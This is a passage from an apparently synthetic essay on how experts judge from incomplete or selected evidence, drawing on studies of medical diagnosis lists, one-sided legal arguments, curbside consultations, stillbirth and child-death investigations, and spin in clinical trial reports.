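Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50 per cent, while those with the long list gave the same possibilities a total of 69 per cent. Most of the difference came from gastroenteritis, which fell from 31 per cent with the short list to 16 per cent with the long one. These doctors had surely all heard of appendicitis, but they allowed less for it when the form did not mention it.

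Forgetting cannot explain the next result. Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old farmer with a heart attack to 52 experienced physicians at Tel Aviv University, and asked each of them for the probability of only one outcome:

| Outcome | Average judged probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
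| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Physicians already know that a patient may die sooner or later than the period in the question, but naming one period was enough to draw their attention to it. All four averages were also too high when judged against survival rates that other researchers had published for such patients.

Redelmeier and colleagues told the physicians that others were evaluating different outcomes, which should have made them less likely to take the question as a hint that their outcome was likely. The researchers also gave the same case to 149 final-year students in Toronto, with only two possible outcomes. Students who judged whether the farmer would survive his hospital stay gave an average probability of 78 per cent, and those who judged whether he would die gave 21 per cent. The total of 99 per cent fits support theory, whereas a general habit of exaggerating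 whatever the question mentions would have pushed it above 100.

Unpacking also affected decisions. Another 148 Toronto students read about a journalist with lupus, an immune disease, who had come to hospital with a fever and headache. Twenty per cent recommended a CT scan of her head when the description ended by mentioning sinusitis as one of many possible diagnoses, compared with 32 per cent when it mentioned sinusitis along with four more serious conditions.

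Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to break up broad categories and to compare diagnoses at a similar level of detail. This seems right for a doctor making her own list, but a longer list is not always better. The experiment did not include the actress's true diagnosis, so neither set of estimates counts as correct. And if listing a cause makes it seem more probable, whoever writes the summary can exploit that. For example, a hospital's lawyer could list six ways a patient's illness might have killed him and leave "an error in treatment" as a single item.

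### Judging a dispute from one side

The fault-tree students might have answered better had they known which branches were missing. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) designed an experiment in which nobody could overlook the missing information. They were interested partly in mock trials, where clients are often dismayed by the strength of the opposing case even when they already know its general form.

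The participants were 137 students at San Jose State University, who read six short legal cases based on real ones. About a quarter acted as jurors, reading the background and both sides' arguments and then voting for one side. The others read either the background alone or the background and one side's arguments, then predicted how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff (the prosecution in criminal cases, the mother in custody cases). At every case, the researchers reminded them that the jurors had seen more information than they had.

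Allowing for the missing side should have been fairly easy, because the arguments added no facts to the background and an attentive reader could guess most of them. For example, if a father in a custody dispute points out that he has more money, the mother will probably reply that she has more time for the child.

Participants also gave a range that they were 90 per cent sure contained the true number of votes. The jurors made the same predictions about their fellow jurors, which provides the comparison in the last row.

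| What participants read | Predicted votes for plaintiff, out of 20 | Width of 90% range, in votes | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 10.3 | 10.8 | 21 |
| Background and plaintiff's arguments | 12.3 | 10.5 | 22 |
| Background and defendant's arguments | 9.5 | 10.3 | 18 |
| Background and both sides' arguments | 11.3 | 11.1 | 18 |

Participants who had read only one side leaned towards it. They were also slightly more confident than people who had read both sides, despite having less information. Their range was 0.7 of a vote narrower.

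The defendant's arguments made predictions more accurate than the background alone did, but the plaintiff's arguments did not. The improvement was probably luck. Participants who knew both sides overestimated the plaintiff's share of the vote by nine percentage points on average, so a push towards the defendant offset an existing error.

The difference between the two one-sided groups averaged 2.8 votes but varied widely between cases. In one civil case, readers of the plaintiff's arguments predicted 15.1 votes for the plaintiff and readers of the defendant's predicted 9.2. In another of the six cases, the predictions were 11.4 and 10.9. The bias was greatest where both sides had strong arguments of about equal force. This is a problem for expert witnesses, because close cases are the most likely to need them. Practice did not help, as the predictions did not change systematically over the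 six cases, while the ranges given by participants with partial information became narrower.

Unlike the fault-tree experiment, this one had a real answer to check predictions against, which was the jurors' votes. The votes measure only what jurors thought, so a participant who predicted them perfectly might still have been wrong about who deserved to win.

Brenner and colleagues also found that the bias shrank greatly when participants had to rate how strong the opponent's side was compared with the side they had read. Participants evidently could estimate the missing side's strength, but many did not do so until asked.

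Hearing the other side can increase people's confidence in the side they heard first. McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002) ran four experiments in which people heard both sides of a dispute. A case that other people had judged to be weak support for one side often made listeners more confident that the opposing side was right. This may be reasonable. A defendant will normally present the best defence he has, so a weak one suggests that he has nothing better, much as silence does in Milgrom's argument about the salesman. The result also suggests that listeners had already made some allowance for the missing side, since a weak defence would raise their confidence in the other side only if they had expected a stronger one.

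### Half of an article

In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) studied people who, unlike Brenner's participants, did not know that they had only half the arguments. They recruited 1,261 American adults online, without selecting for expertise, and gave them an article about an imaginary school whose water supply was drying up. The school board had to decide whether to merge with another school.

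A control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral fact. The other participants read the neutral fact and the three arguments for only one side. In the control group, 55 per cent recommended a merger, compared with about 88 per cent of those who read only the arguments for merging and about 23 per cent of those who read only the arguments against.

Participants who read only half the arguments rated their information as highly as the control group did, and felt equally competent to decide. They were more confident in their recommendation than the control group (71 out of 100, compared with 65). They also expected about two thirds of other people to agree with them, whichever half they had read.

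Gehlbach and colleagues anticipate the objection that this result is obvious, since the participants could not have known that anything was missing. They reply that people outside the laboratory are often in the same position. The adequacy scale limits what I would conclude from this, because its five questions covered trustworthiness, relevance and importance as well as quantity, and a one-sided article can score well on most of those.

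Participants answered a separate question about whether they understood enough of the key details to decide. The results were similar, with every group averaging around two thirds of the scale.

Some participants then read a second article containing the arguments they had missed. Gehlbach and colleagues had expected them to keep their first recommendation, and about two thirds did. But the other third changed their minds, which brought support for a merger to 52 per cent, close to the control group's 55. Average confidence fell from 71 to 67. Reading the missing arguments thus removed most of the selection's effect on the group as a whole. It is impossible to say whether it improved anyone's recommendation, because the imaginary school had no right answer. An earlier experiment by the same team, with a smaller and less varied sample, had produced similar results.

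### Allowing for selection

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) used a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* to test whether people are as suspicious of silence as Milgrom's buyers are. One player learned a number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a second player or stay silent, but could not lie. The second player earned more the closer their guess was to the number, and the first earned more the higher that guess was.

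The players with high numbers generally showed them, as the theory predicts, but players with low numbers often stayed silent. Silence benefited them because many guessers were not suspicious enough and guessed too high. The guessers did better with repeated feedback about the numbers they had been guessing. Experts who judge from records seldom get such feedback, since few ever see what was left out of a file.

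In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) replaced the strategic opponent with a computer. Participants estimated an average from a set of numbers, but saw only those the computer selected under a rule they knew. The selection favoured numbers that agreed with their first impression. A substantial share of participants averaged only the numbers they saw. Further tests suggested that many of them never thought of the hidden numbers, and that this happened more often when the problem was more complicated.

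News coverage may have a similar effect. Slovic and colleagues describe a comparison of people's estimates of deaths from 41 causes with the coverage in two American newspapers. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents. The participants, who were students and members of a civic organisation, thought accidents and diseases killed about the same number of people. Across all the causes, their estimates had a correlation of about 0.70 with the number of deaths reported in the papers. Slovic and colleagues point out that newspapers may also be responding to what readers already consider important. This makes the comparison weaker evidence of selection neglect than Enke's experiment.

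### Unnoticed gaps and insufficient corrections

People in these experiments made two different errors. One was failing to notice that information was missing, as Gehlbach's participants did. The other was knowing it was missing but correcting too little, as when Brenner's participants still leaned towards the side they had read. The fault-tree students were somewhere in between, because "all other problems" reminded them that other causes existed without naming any. Enke's results show that the two errors can also combine, because a person may fully understand that the information was selected and then not think of it while working out the answer.

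These errors need different remedies. A checklist of what a complete file should contain can expose a gap that a reader would otherwise overlook. Labelling a document "excerpt" will do less for a reader who already knows it is one. Brenner's remedy suggests asking such a reader to estimate how strong the missing evidence is likely to be before giving a verdict.

The evidence that professionals share these weaknesses is strongest for unlisted causes. Mechanics assigned too little probability to causes missing from the list, and both junior doctors and experienced physicians assigned too little to unspecified possibilities. However, the doctors were judging a one-paragraph written case. In a hospital they could have ordered a test or asked a colleague, so the size of the effect may differ in practice.

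None of the experiments described here on one-sided arguments or selective disclosure tested professionals on their own kind of case. Lawyers and accident investigators are unlikely to be immune to the bias, but their training might well reduce it. The finding that people overlook missing information probably applies least to routine work. A coroner knows that a file on a sudden death normally includes toxicology, so she can spot its absence much more easily than someone reading about an imaginary school could spot a missing argument. With a new kind of accident, she would not know what the file should contain.

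Professionals may also find it harder to change their minds when they see the rest of the record. Gehlbach and colleagues contrast their result with a well-known 1979 experiment on capital punishment, in which people with strong opinions kept them after reading mixed evidence. An expert who has signed a report has a position to defend, whereas few people have strong opinions about an imaginary school's water supply, like the one in Gehlbach and colleagues' experiment.

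Experts can also misjudge how much they do not know. Slovic and colleagues describe a 1976 test in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it. If each range had really had a 50 per cent chance and the engineers' errors had been independent, this would have happened in only about one in 128 such tests.

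## Clinicians who judge the same patient from less and from more

Redelmeier and colleagues gave doctors written cases, but other researchers have followed real patients whom clinicians judged from a brief account and again from a fuller one. The fuller record usually came from an examination, a pathologist's report or an autopsy, so it added new observations rather than just restoring omitted information.

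### A colleague's account and the patient's chart

The Denver study, *Prospective comparison of curbside versus formal consultations*, used incomplete accounts from everyday practice. In a curbside consultation, a doctor asks a colleague for advice about a patient the colleague is not asked to see. Eighteen hospitalists, who specialise in treating people in hospital, recorded every such request they received on selected weekdays over a year. In 47 of the 50 cases, the team asking for advice also agreed to a formal consultation. Of those 47 patients, 21 were psychiatrists' patients. Most of the questions concerned treatment or further tests, and only ten asked for a diagnosis, so the study is more about advice than about judgements of cause.

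The first hospitalist could ask the colleague unlimited questions but could not read the chart. Within a few hours, a second hospitalist, who at first knew only who the patient was and what the colleague had asked, took a history, examined the patient and read the chart. The two hospitalists then met to compare what they had learned and advised. They called the colleague's account inaccurate if it differed from what the second hospitalist found, and incomplete if it left something out.

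By this standard 24 of the 47 accounts were faulty. Thirteen contained errors and 16 had omissions, including five with both.

| | Faulty account (24 patients) | Sound account (23 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Second doctor gave different advice | 19 | 7 |
| Formal consultation changed the patient's management | 22 | 6 |
| The change was a major one | 10 | 0 |
| Doctors judged the curbside consultation insufficient | 16 | 2 |

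Management changed slightly more often than advice because the second doctor sometimes found a problem that nobody had asked about. For example, one colleague asked when to repeat a chest X-ray in a patient with low oxygen. The patient had sepsis with a bacterium resistant to several drugs, and the formal consultation led to a change of antibiotics.

The researchers found no way to predict which accounts would be faulty. Senior doctors gave faulty accounts about as often as junior ones, and the department asking, the topic of its question and the number of questions the hospitalist asked made no detectable difference. The hospitalists asked at least three questions in 39 of the 47 cases. But doctors can ask only about gaps they have thought of, and one who hears about a chest X-ray may have no reason to ask about resistant bacteria.

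The hospitalists' own feeling that a patient needed a formal consultation did not predict a faulty account either. This seems to contradict the last row of the table, probably because the two judgements were made at different times. The first doctor noted during the request whether the question seemed too complex for informal advice, and the two doctors compared notes before judging whether that advice had been sufficient.

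Specialists sometimes notice that they have been told too little. Patterson and Wootton (2013), in *A web-based telemedicine system for low-resource settings 13 years on*, surveyed users of a charity's network through which health workers in poorer countries consult specialists abroad. The specialists rated the information they had received as inadequate in 30 per cent of 108 replies, mostly because clinical details, images or test results were missing, but they had still given advice. The referring health workers also answered the survey for 17 of these cases. They found the advice helpful in 13 and changed the diagnosis in five, though nobody checked whether the new diagnoses were right.

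### How much change the faulty accounts explain

The second Denver doctor was a different person and could examine the patient, so some changes in management would have occurred however good the colleague's account was. Management changed for six of the 23 patients with sound accounts, or 26 per cent. At that rate, about six of the 24 patients with faulty accounts would have had a change anyway, so the faults may account for roughly 16 of the 22 changes in that group.

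That estimate is imprecise, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for six out of 23 is about 12 to 47 per cent. The faults might therefore explain between 11 and 19 of the 22 changes. The contrast is clearer for major changes, all ten of which followed a faulty account.

A more serious problem is that the same two doctors decided, at the same meeting, whether the account was faulty and whether the advice had changed. Two doctors who have just found that they disagree will look for a missing fact to explain it, and will probably find one, because any short account of a patient leaves something out. Doctors who agree have less reason to look. Faulty accounts and changed advice would therefore appear to coincide more often than they really did.

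An independent reviewer with more than 35 years' experience checked some of the hospitalists' judgements. The reviewer agreed that management had changed in 24 of the 28 cases where the hospitalists thought so, and saw a change in five others. The kappa calculated from these figures is 0.60, which indicates moderate agreement. The reviewer also assessed whether the curbside consultation would have been enough, but did not independently classify the accounts as sound or faulty.

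The researchers concluded that faulty accounts made the advice less accurate, but they measured differences in advice and did not follow the patients to see whose advice worked better. The second doctor's advice in the sepsis case is hard to doubt. But some of the differences were as small as the choice of diabetes tablets, on which two competent doctors might disagree even with the same chart.

### Stillbirths judged in three steps

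Having one doctor review every stage removes differences between doctors. Miller, Minturn and colleagues (2016), in *Stillbirth evaluation*, had a specialist in high-risk pregnancy review 144 stillbirths at Northwestern University in Chicago. She first read the clinical history and laboratory results, then the pathologist's report on the placenta, and finally the autopsy report if there was one. At each step she recorded a cause of death before seeing the later evidence, and rated it probable if it had very likely killed the baby directly, or possible if it might have contributed.

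| Evidence read so far | Stillbirths | Probable cause identified |
|---|---|---|
| History and laboratory results | 144 | 35 (24%) |
| Plus placental report | 144 | 88 (61%) |
| Plus autopsy | 104 | 78 (75%) |

The last row covers fewer babies because 40 babies did not have an autopsy. The history and laboratory results had already identified a probable cause for 17 of those 40, compared with 18 of the 104 who had an autopsy. Miller and colleagues suspect that doctors recommended autopsy more strongly when they expected to learn more from it.

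The step from 61 to 75 per cent therefore does not measure what autopsy added. The article does not give the middle figure for the 104 babies separately, but the other figures set limits on it. If none of the 40 other babies lost a probable cause when the placental report was added, between 17 and 40 of them had one afterwards. Between 48 and 71 of the 104 then had a probable cause before the autopsy, and the autopsy raised that number by between seven and 30.

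With the placental report, the reviewer changed some of the causes she had already named and found causes for deaths she had left unexplained. After the first step, she had named a possible or probable cause for 65 deaths. The number she attributed to the mother's medical conditions then fell from 16 to nine, and three other categories lost five deaths between them, so at least 12 of the 65 must have moved to a different category. Deaths attributed to the placenta rose from four to 83, and deaths with no suggested cause fell from 79 to eight.

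Nobody reread the first set of records as a control. In Maastricht, a committee that reread identical records reversed eight of 23 judgements of preventability, so the Chicago reviewer might have changed some judgements even without new evidence. But rereading alone could hardly explain a fall from 79 unexplained deaths to eight.

It is less certain that the new verdicts were correct. Under the classification system, severe damage to the placenta's blood vessels could count as a probable cause, so a report of that damage was enough to establish the verdict. The study included no placentas from live births, which could have shown how often babies survive similar damage. The reviewer could also consult the pathologist who had examined all the placentas and performed the autopsies.

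Of the two later steps, the placental report more often changed the recommended care for a future pregnancy. It did so in 52 of the 144 cases, usually by adding ultrasound scans to monitor the baby's growth. The autopsy did so in only six of 104, but those changes could be quite specific. In one case, the autopsy found a massive brain haemorrhage, which led to a recommendation to test for an immune disorder that destroys a baby's platelets.

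*Clinical Utility of Stillbirth Investigations in Australia* (Marsden, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the three steps with 695 stillbirths from 18 hospitals. A clinician and a pathologist assessed each death independently, without knowing the cause the hospital had assigned, and another panel settled disagreements. The cause changed after the placental report in 310 cases, or 47 per cent. In 301 of these the new cause was in the placenta, and in the other nine it was an infection.

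Some of that 47 per cent may be due to the classification the assessors used. It dates from 2018 and has a separate category for placental causes, which the version in force for most of the study period lacked. Marsden and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the results. Assessors using the older version might have changed fewer verdicts after reading the same placental reports.

The Australian assessors also recorded whether each investigation had confirmed a cause or excluded one.

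| Investigation | Confirmed a cause | Excluded a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Placental histology | 379 | 232 |
| Comprehensive maternal history | 325 | 242 |
| Full autopsy | 136 | 120 |
| Genetic analysis | 45 | 478 |
| Test for the baby's blood in the mother's circulation | 30 | 368 |

A study that counts only changed verdicts would show almost no benefit from the last two investigations. But a normal genetic result makes the remaining explanations more probable, so an expert without that result might reach the same verdict but would have less reason to be confident in it. Even with all the available results, the assessors could not explain 167 of the 695 deaths.

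### Child deaths before and after tissue sampling

The Child Health and Mortality Prevention Surveillance network (CHAMPS) investigates stillbirths and deaths of young children in Africa and South Asia, where full autopsies are rare. Soon after death, its staff use needles to take small samples from the organs, a method called minimally invasive tissue sampling. At each site, a panel of experts then assigns the causes of death using the tissue and laboratory results, the clinical notes and an interview with the family. Because the panels consider this evidence together, their routine conclusions do not show what they would have decided without the tissue results.

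In *The contribution of minimally invasive tissue sampling*, Voskuijl, Chasweka and colleagues (2025) applied the network's rules in stages to the deaths of 29 children at a hospital in Blantyre, Malawi. Two paediatricians first assigned causes from the clinical notes. For ten children who had taken part in another study, they then added that study's detailed measurements and tests. Finally, they joined an infectious disease specialist and two pathologists on a panel that had all the evidence, including the tissue results.

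The researchers had expected tissue sampling to add to or alter the clinical diagnosis in 30 per cent of cases. It did so for 28 of the 29 children (97 per cent). This figure is not comparable with the 47 per cent in Australia, because Marsden and colleagues counted changes in one main cause per death, whereas Voskuijl and colleagues counted any new or more precise diagnosis.

Many of the changes the Malawian panel made were refinements. It adjusted 23 diagnoses in the chain of events that led to death, and in 17 of these it only named the microbe behind an infection that the paediatricians had already identified. It also added 21 conditions that had contributed to a death without causing it. Thirteen of these were stunted growth, and for 12 of those 13 children the notes gave no height, which someone could have measured with a tape while the child was alive.

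By a stricter measure, the panel added at least one new condition to the causal chain for 17 of the 29 children, most often pneumonia or sepsis. A few verdicts changed completely. Doctors had thought one child had cerebral malaria, but the liver sample showed extensive cell death, and the panel attributed the child's brain symptoms to liver failure. Doctors had diagnosed another child with a respiratory infection, but the child had Kaposi's sarcoma (a cancer) and bleeding in the lungs.

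The extra research data were more measurements of the kind doctors already had, and they made much less difference than the tissue, which doctors could not have taken from a living child. In the ten children who had such data, they added three diagnoses of anaemia, one of stunting and one of exposure to HIV, and showed that two children thought only to have been exposed to HIV were infected. The causes were otherwise the same.

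The full panel also rated a larger share of its diagnoses as certain, 113 of 142 compared with the paediatricians' 49 of 99. The rating follows written rules about which evidence is available, so it tends to rise as results arrive, whether or not the diagnosis is right. It can also fall, as in two children whose gastroenteritis the panel attributed to *Salmonella*. The rules required a record of fever for that diagnosis to be rated certain, and the notes contained none.

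Some of the added diagnoses may be due to the three extra specialists rather than the tissue. The laboratory tests were also sensitive enough to detect microbes that had played no part in the death, so the panel required supporting evidence from both the tissue and the clinical picture. Gastroenteritis was an exception because the procedure does not sample the gut.

Leulseged, Bethencourt and colleagues (2024) made a larger but looser comparison in *Clinicopathological discrepancies in the diagnoses of childhood causes of death*. They compared treating doctors' recorded diagnoses with the CHAMPS panels' verdicts on 881 children and found discrepancies in 348 cases (40 per cent). The doctors and the panels were different people, so differences in evidence do not explain every discrepancy. But the panels had read the doctors' notes, which may have made them more likely to agree with the doctors.

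The discrepancies differed greatly between diseases. Treating doctors had recorded sepsis in only 96 of the 258 children in whom the panels found it, but they tended to overdiagnose malaria. The panels accepted 114 of their malaria diagnoses and rejected 167. Leulseged and colleagues note that rapid malaria tests can stay positive for weeks after a cure, and that people in these regions may carry the parasite without being ill. Doctors who diagnosed malaria from such a test had a genuine result but lacked the evidence that something else had killed the child.

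The discrepancy rate was also higher when the panel listed more causes. Among children with a single cause of death, 10 of 250 had a major diagnostic error, compared with 109 of 142 children with more than three causes. Complicated illnesses are harder to diagnose, but part of the difference arises because a longer list gives the treating doctor more causes to miss.

Families can supply some of what the notes leave out, but how much they can supply alone is uncertain because the main CHAMPS comparison used software to interpret their answers. Assefa, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of causes of stillbirth and child deaths*, ran a standard program on interviews about 2,853 deaths and compared the share of deaths it assigned to each cause with the panels' figures. They rated the agreement as poor. But the program used only the coded answers, not the families' own narratives, which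 the panels had read.

### Psychiatric diagnosis from several sources

Psychiatrists particularly need relatives' accounts because they cannot confirm most mental disorders with a tissue sample. Researchers often use a "best-estimate" diagnosis instead. An interviewer asks the patient a structured set of questions, and experienced clinicians then combine the answers with medical records and information from relatives.

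Each source can fill gaps in the others. A patient who is depressed on the day of the interview may not mention a manic episode six years earlier, or may remember it only as a time when he felt well. A hospital admission note or his sister's account of that year could change the diagnosis from depression to bipolar disorder, which calls for different treatment.

A best-estimate diagnosis is a reasonable standard for judging a short interview but a poor one for judging the value of the records, because the clinicians who made it used the same records. Suppose that diagnoses match the best estimate in 70 per cent of patients when based on the interview alone, and in 85 per cent when based on the interview and records. Some of that improvement is inevitable given the shared source. If an old note contains a mistaken diagnosis of schizophrenia, both the clinicians who made the best estimate and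 the reader of the records may repeat it, and their shared error will count as a correct diagnosis. The course of the illness over the next few years would be a more independent test, though it would take much longer and treatment could affect the result.

A similar difficulty arises when researchers check the diagnoses in clinical notes against the CHAMPS panels' conclusions, because the panels have read those notes too.

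### Checks against a full autopsy

Causes of death judged from tissue samples can be checked against a complete autopsy of the same body. *Validating a Minimally Invasive Tissue Sampling (MITS) Method* did this in a pilot study of stillbirths and newborn deaths. Needle samples alone often gave too little information to assign a cause. When the investigators read the samples together with the clinical data, their conclusions matched the autopsy in 93 per cent of stillbirths and 67 per cent of newborn deaths.

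How much the notes add may depend on the case. *Diagnostic accuracy of a simplified minimally invasive tissue sampling protocol for stillbirths*, which tested the method on a larger group of stillbirths, cites earlier work in which investigators had no clinical data. Their conclusions agreed well with full autopsy for stillbirths (kappa 0.78) but much less well for newborns (kappa 0.40). In the newer study, an accurate diagnosis required both the placenta and the lungs in 79 per cent of cases, and for most of those the pathology results were sufficient without the notes.

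An autopsy can also show whether experts know when they have enough information to judge the cause of death. van der Gugten, Wemeijer and colleagues (2026), in *Autopsy in sudden unexplained death in youth*, studied 66 Dutch children aged two to 18 who had died suddenly. Two panels, each with a paediatrician and a forensic physician, independently reviewed everything available before the autopsy, including the medical history, scans, blood chemistry and rapid tests for infections and drugs. They named a presumed cause for 60 children, but considered the cause certain enough to do without an autopsy in only seven. A later review that included the autopsy reached the same conclusion in all seven cases.

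Five of the seven children had died of an obstructed bowel that was visible on a scan, and the other two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes detectable in blood chemistry. The panels therefore already had the evidence that established the cause of death. They wanted an autopsy for all 20 children who turned out to have died of heart or blood vessel disease, and for all 16 who had died of an infection.

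Seven correct verdicts are not many, since panels that were wrong one time in three would still get all seven right about 6 per cent of the time. But the panels were right to be cautious about the other cases. They had suggested a cause for all but six deaths, while the final review left 11 unexplained, so at least five children had a presumed cause before the autopsy and no established cause after it.

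## Published summaries and full trial reports

A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know whether it helps or harms similar patients as a group. The evidence usually comes from a clinical trial that the doctor sees only as a published summary. According to *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (2026), clinicians and policymakers often rely heavily on abstracts and conclusions because full articles take time to read and are not always accessible.

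### From the patient's file to the abstract

In a drug company's trial, staff record each participant's measurements and symptoms on case report forms. Coders give every symptom a standard label so that statisticians can count it. The company then writes a clinical study report. *Risk of bias in industry-funded oseltamivir trials* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) divides this document into a core report, laid out like a very long journal article, and appendices, which include the protocol (the plan of the trial), the statistical analysis plan and the randomisation list. Authors condense the results into a journal article, and the article into an abstract.

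| Step | What the reader typically loses |
|---|---|
| Case report forms to coded data | The original description of each symptom |
| Coded data to core report | Individual participants, who become totals and averages |
| Full study report to journal article | The protocol, the analysis plan, and the dates on which anyone changed them |
| Journal article to abstract | Most of the methods and most of the outcomes |

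Published articles omit much of what full study reports contain. For trials of the painkiller diclofenac, the study reports averaged 181 pages and the published versions 13, according to *Diclofenac Potassium in Acute Postoperative Pain and Dysmenorrhoea*. IQWiG, a German institute that assesses drugs, checked documents from 16 of its assessments for 12 items needed to evaluate a trial, such as how the researchers randomised participants and what adverse events occurred. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* states that study reports had complete information on 90 per cent of the items, entries in trial registries on 51 per cent and journal articles on 46 per cent. IQWiG had 192 articles but only 101 study reports, so part of the difference may come from comparing different trials rather than different types of document.

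A journal article may still be enough to estimate the average effect on blood pressure, but not to find out whether the researchers changed their plan halfway through. Readers also cannot learn about an unpublished trial from an article on a different one. When IQWiG assessed the antidepressant reboxetine, the manufacturer provided the study reports only after an intense public debate. These reports covered some trials that had not been published at all, and they cast doubt on the earlier evidence.

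### Favourable wording

Spin is wording that makes a treatment look more beneficial than the results show. In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), Boutron, Altman and colleagues measured its effect in a randomised trial called SPIIN. They took published abstracts of cancer trials that had favourable conclusions even though the main result was not statistically significant, and rewrote them without the spin. They randomly assigned 150 clinicians to rate an original abstract and 150 to rate a rewritten one. The clinicians were unusually well qualified, since all had published trials, run trials or reviewed applications for French national research grants.

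Clinicians who read summaries with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial, on a scale from 0 to 10, than those who read summaries without it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). This effect is small relative to the variation between clinicians. Judging from the interval, individual ratings had a standard deviation of nearly three points, so a random clinician from the spin group would have given a higher rating than a random clinician from the other group about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if spin had no effect.

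The same clinicians rated the trials with spin as 0.59 points less rigorous and were more interested in reading the full article. (The published interval for rigour, −1.13 to 0.05, includes zero, which is inconsistent with the reported P value of 0.034. The upper limit is probably missing a minus sign.) Spin seems to have made them both slightly suspicious and slightly more impressed, much as Brenner's participants leaned towards an account they knew to be one-sided.

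*Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* describes a later trial, DOCTOR ("Do Overstated Conclusions Trick Our Readers?"), which randomly gave 567 Japanese primary care physicians abstracts with or without overstatement. The two groups did not differ significantly in how beneficial they thought the treatment was. SPIIN had found an effect among trial researchers, who might have been expected to be harder to sway than family doctors. But its interval began barely above zero, so both results are compatible with a real effect that is very small.

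Spin had a larger effect in news stories. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of spin* reports on 900 participants, who rated how likely a treatment was to benefit patients. Spin raised the average rating from 5.8 to 7.5 out of 10 for stories about research that had not yet reached human trials, and from 5.8 to 7.6 for stories about early non-randomised trials. These differences are more than twice the one in SPIIN, perhaps because news stories give readers fewer figures to check the wording against.

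A careful reader can often detect spin without consulting another document, for example when the conclusion recommends a drug but the abstract gives a non-significant result for the main outcome. Spin is harder to spot when authors omit the main outcome and report a secondary one that came out better. *Overstatements in abstract conclusions claiming effectiveness of interventions in psychiatry* found overstatement in a third of the articles it examined, and advises readers to look up the specified outcomes in the full text because the conclusion alone reveals so little. However, the full text can also contain spin. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* reviewed 93 trials with non-significant main results and found spin in 57 per cent of abstracts and 67 per cent of main texts.

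Two simple remedies have had disappointing results. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) found no evidence that these disclosures had a large effect on general practitioners' confidence in the conclusions. Ghannad and colleagues report in *An unsuccessful initiative to reduce ‘spin’ in biomedical literature* that an editorial intervention to reduce spin in the conclusions of submitted manuscripts had no significant effect in a randomised trial.

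### Oseltamivir with and without the appendices

The influenza drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu) offered a rare chance to compare judgements of the same trials at two levels of detail. *Reporting bias in medical research* recounts that Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of treatments, had earlier relied on an analysis of ten industry-sponsored trials, only two of which had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. For a 2012 update, the reviewers used core reports. The manufacturer, Roche, refused for about three years to provide the full study reports, then released them in 2013.

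Jefferson and colleagues compared the risk-of-bias ratings given to 14 trials before and after that release. Assessors used a standard Cochrane tool to rate the risk as high, low or unclear on points such as randomisation, blinding, missing data and selective reporting. The ratings are judgements of how far to trust a trial, and a drug may work even if its trial was poor.

With the full reports, the assessors changed 34 of 62 "low" ratings and 28 of 42 "unclear" ratings to "high". They did not lower any "high" ratings. Jefferson and colleagues concluded that they judged bias to be higher when they had more information.

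But the assessors had also changed the rules. They no longer allowed "unclear" for the full reports, and scored missing information as "high", on the grounds that a full report has no page limit and therefore no excuse for leaving things out. After a peer reviewer objected, they published the results with "unclear" restored:

| Rating from core report | High with full report | Unclear with full report | Low with full report | Total |
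|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 11 | 15 | 0 | 26 |
| Unclear | 1 | 27 | 14 | 42 |
| Low | 12 | 22 | 28 | 62 |
| Total | 24 | 64 | 42 | 130 |

Only 12 ratings changed from "low" to "high", and the total number of "high" ratings fell slightly, from 26 to 24. When the full report resolved an unclear point, it favoured the trial 14 times out of 15. The main change was in confidence, as 37 of the 88 previously definite ratings (42 per cent) became unclear. Jefferson and colleagues give this figure as 29 per cent, but that is the share of all 130 ratings, including those that were already unclear.

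Scoring missing information as "high" risk of bias assumes that the information is unfavourable, as buyers in Milgrom's model assume when a seller withholds something. This is less fair if the missing document never existed, although a trial without a proper randomisation list has a problem anyway.

Some of the new doubts were specific enough to be persuasive. The placebo contained dehydrocholic acid, which the active capsules did not, and nobody knew what effect that had. Only one of the 14 trials had a protocol dated before the first participants enrolled, and only two had a statistical plan that clearly predated enrolment. No report gave a clear date for unblinding, when researchers learn who received the drug. Without those dates, an assessor cannot rule out that somebody chose the analysis after seeing the results. Assessors cannot make this kind of check from journal articles, which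 are all written after the trial.

Different people made the two sets of ratings, which is a common weakness in such comparisons. An external reviewer rated the core reports from extracted data. One reviewer made the later ratings, a second checked them, and the whole team, which had spent years trying to obtain the reports, discussed them. The team describes long debates and a high level of subjectivity. Nobody rated the core reports again as a control.

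Fuller reports can also improve an assessor's opinion of a trial. In the diclofenac trials, the study reports showed proper randomisation and blinding that the published articles left out, so readers of the articles had judged the risk of bias to be higher than it was.

It is still hard to say whether doubts about oseltamivir's trials explain its reputation. A later meta-analysis, *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*, concluded with moderate certainty that the drug has little or no effect on hospital admissions. The industry-sponsored trials alone suggested a benefit among infected patients. Bias might explain that result, but so might the test for infection, because the industry trials used viral culture, whereas modern PCR tests can detect milder cases.

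### Study 329

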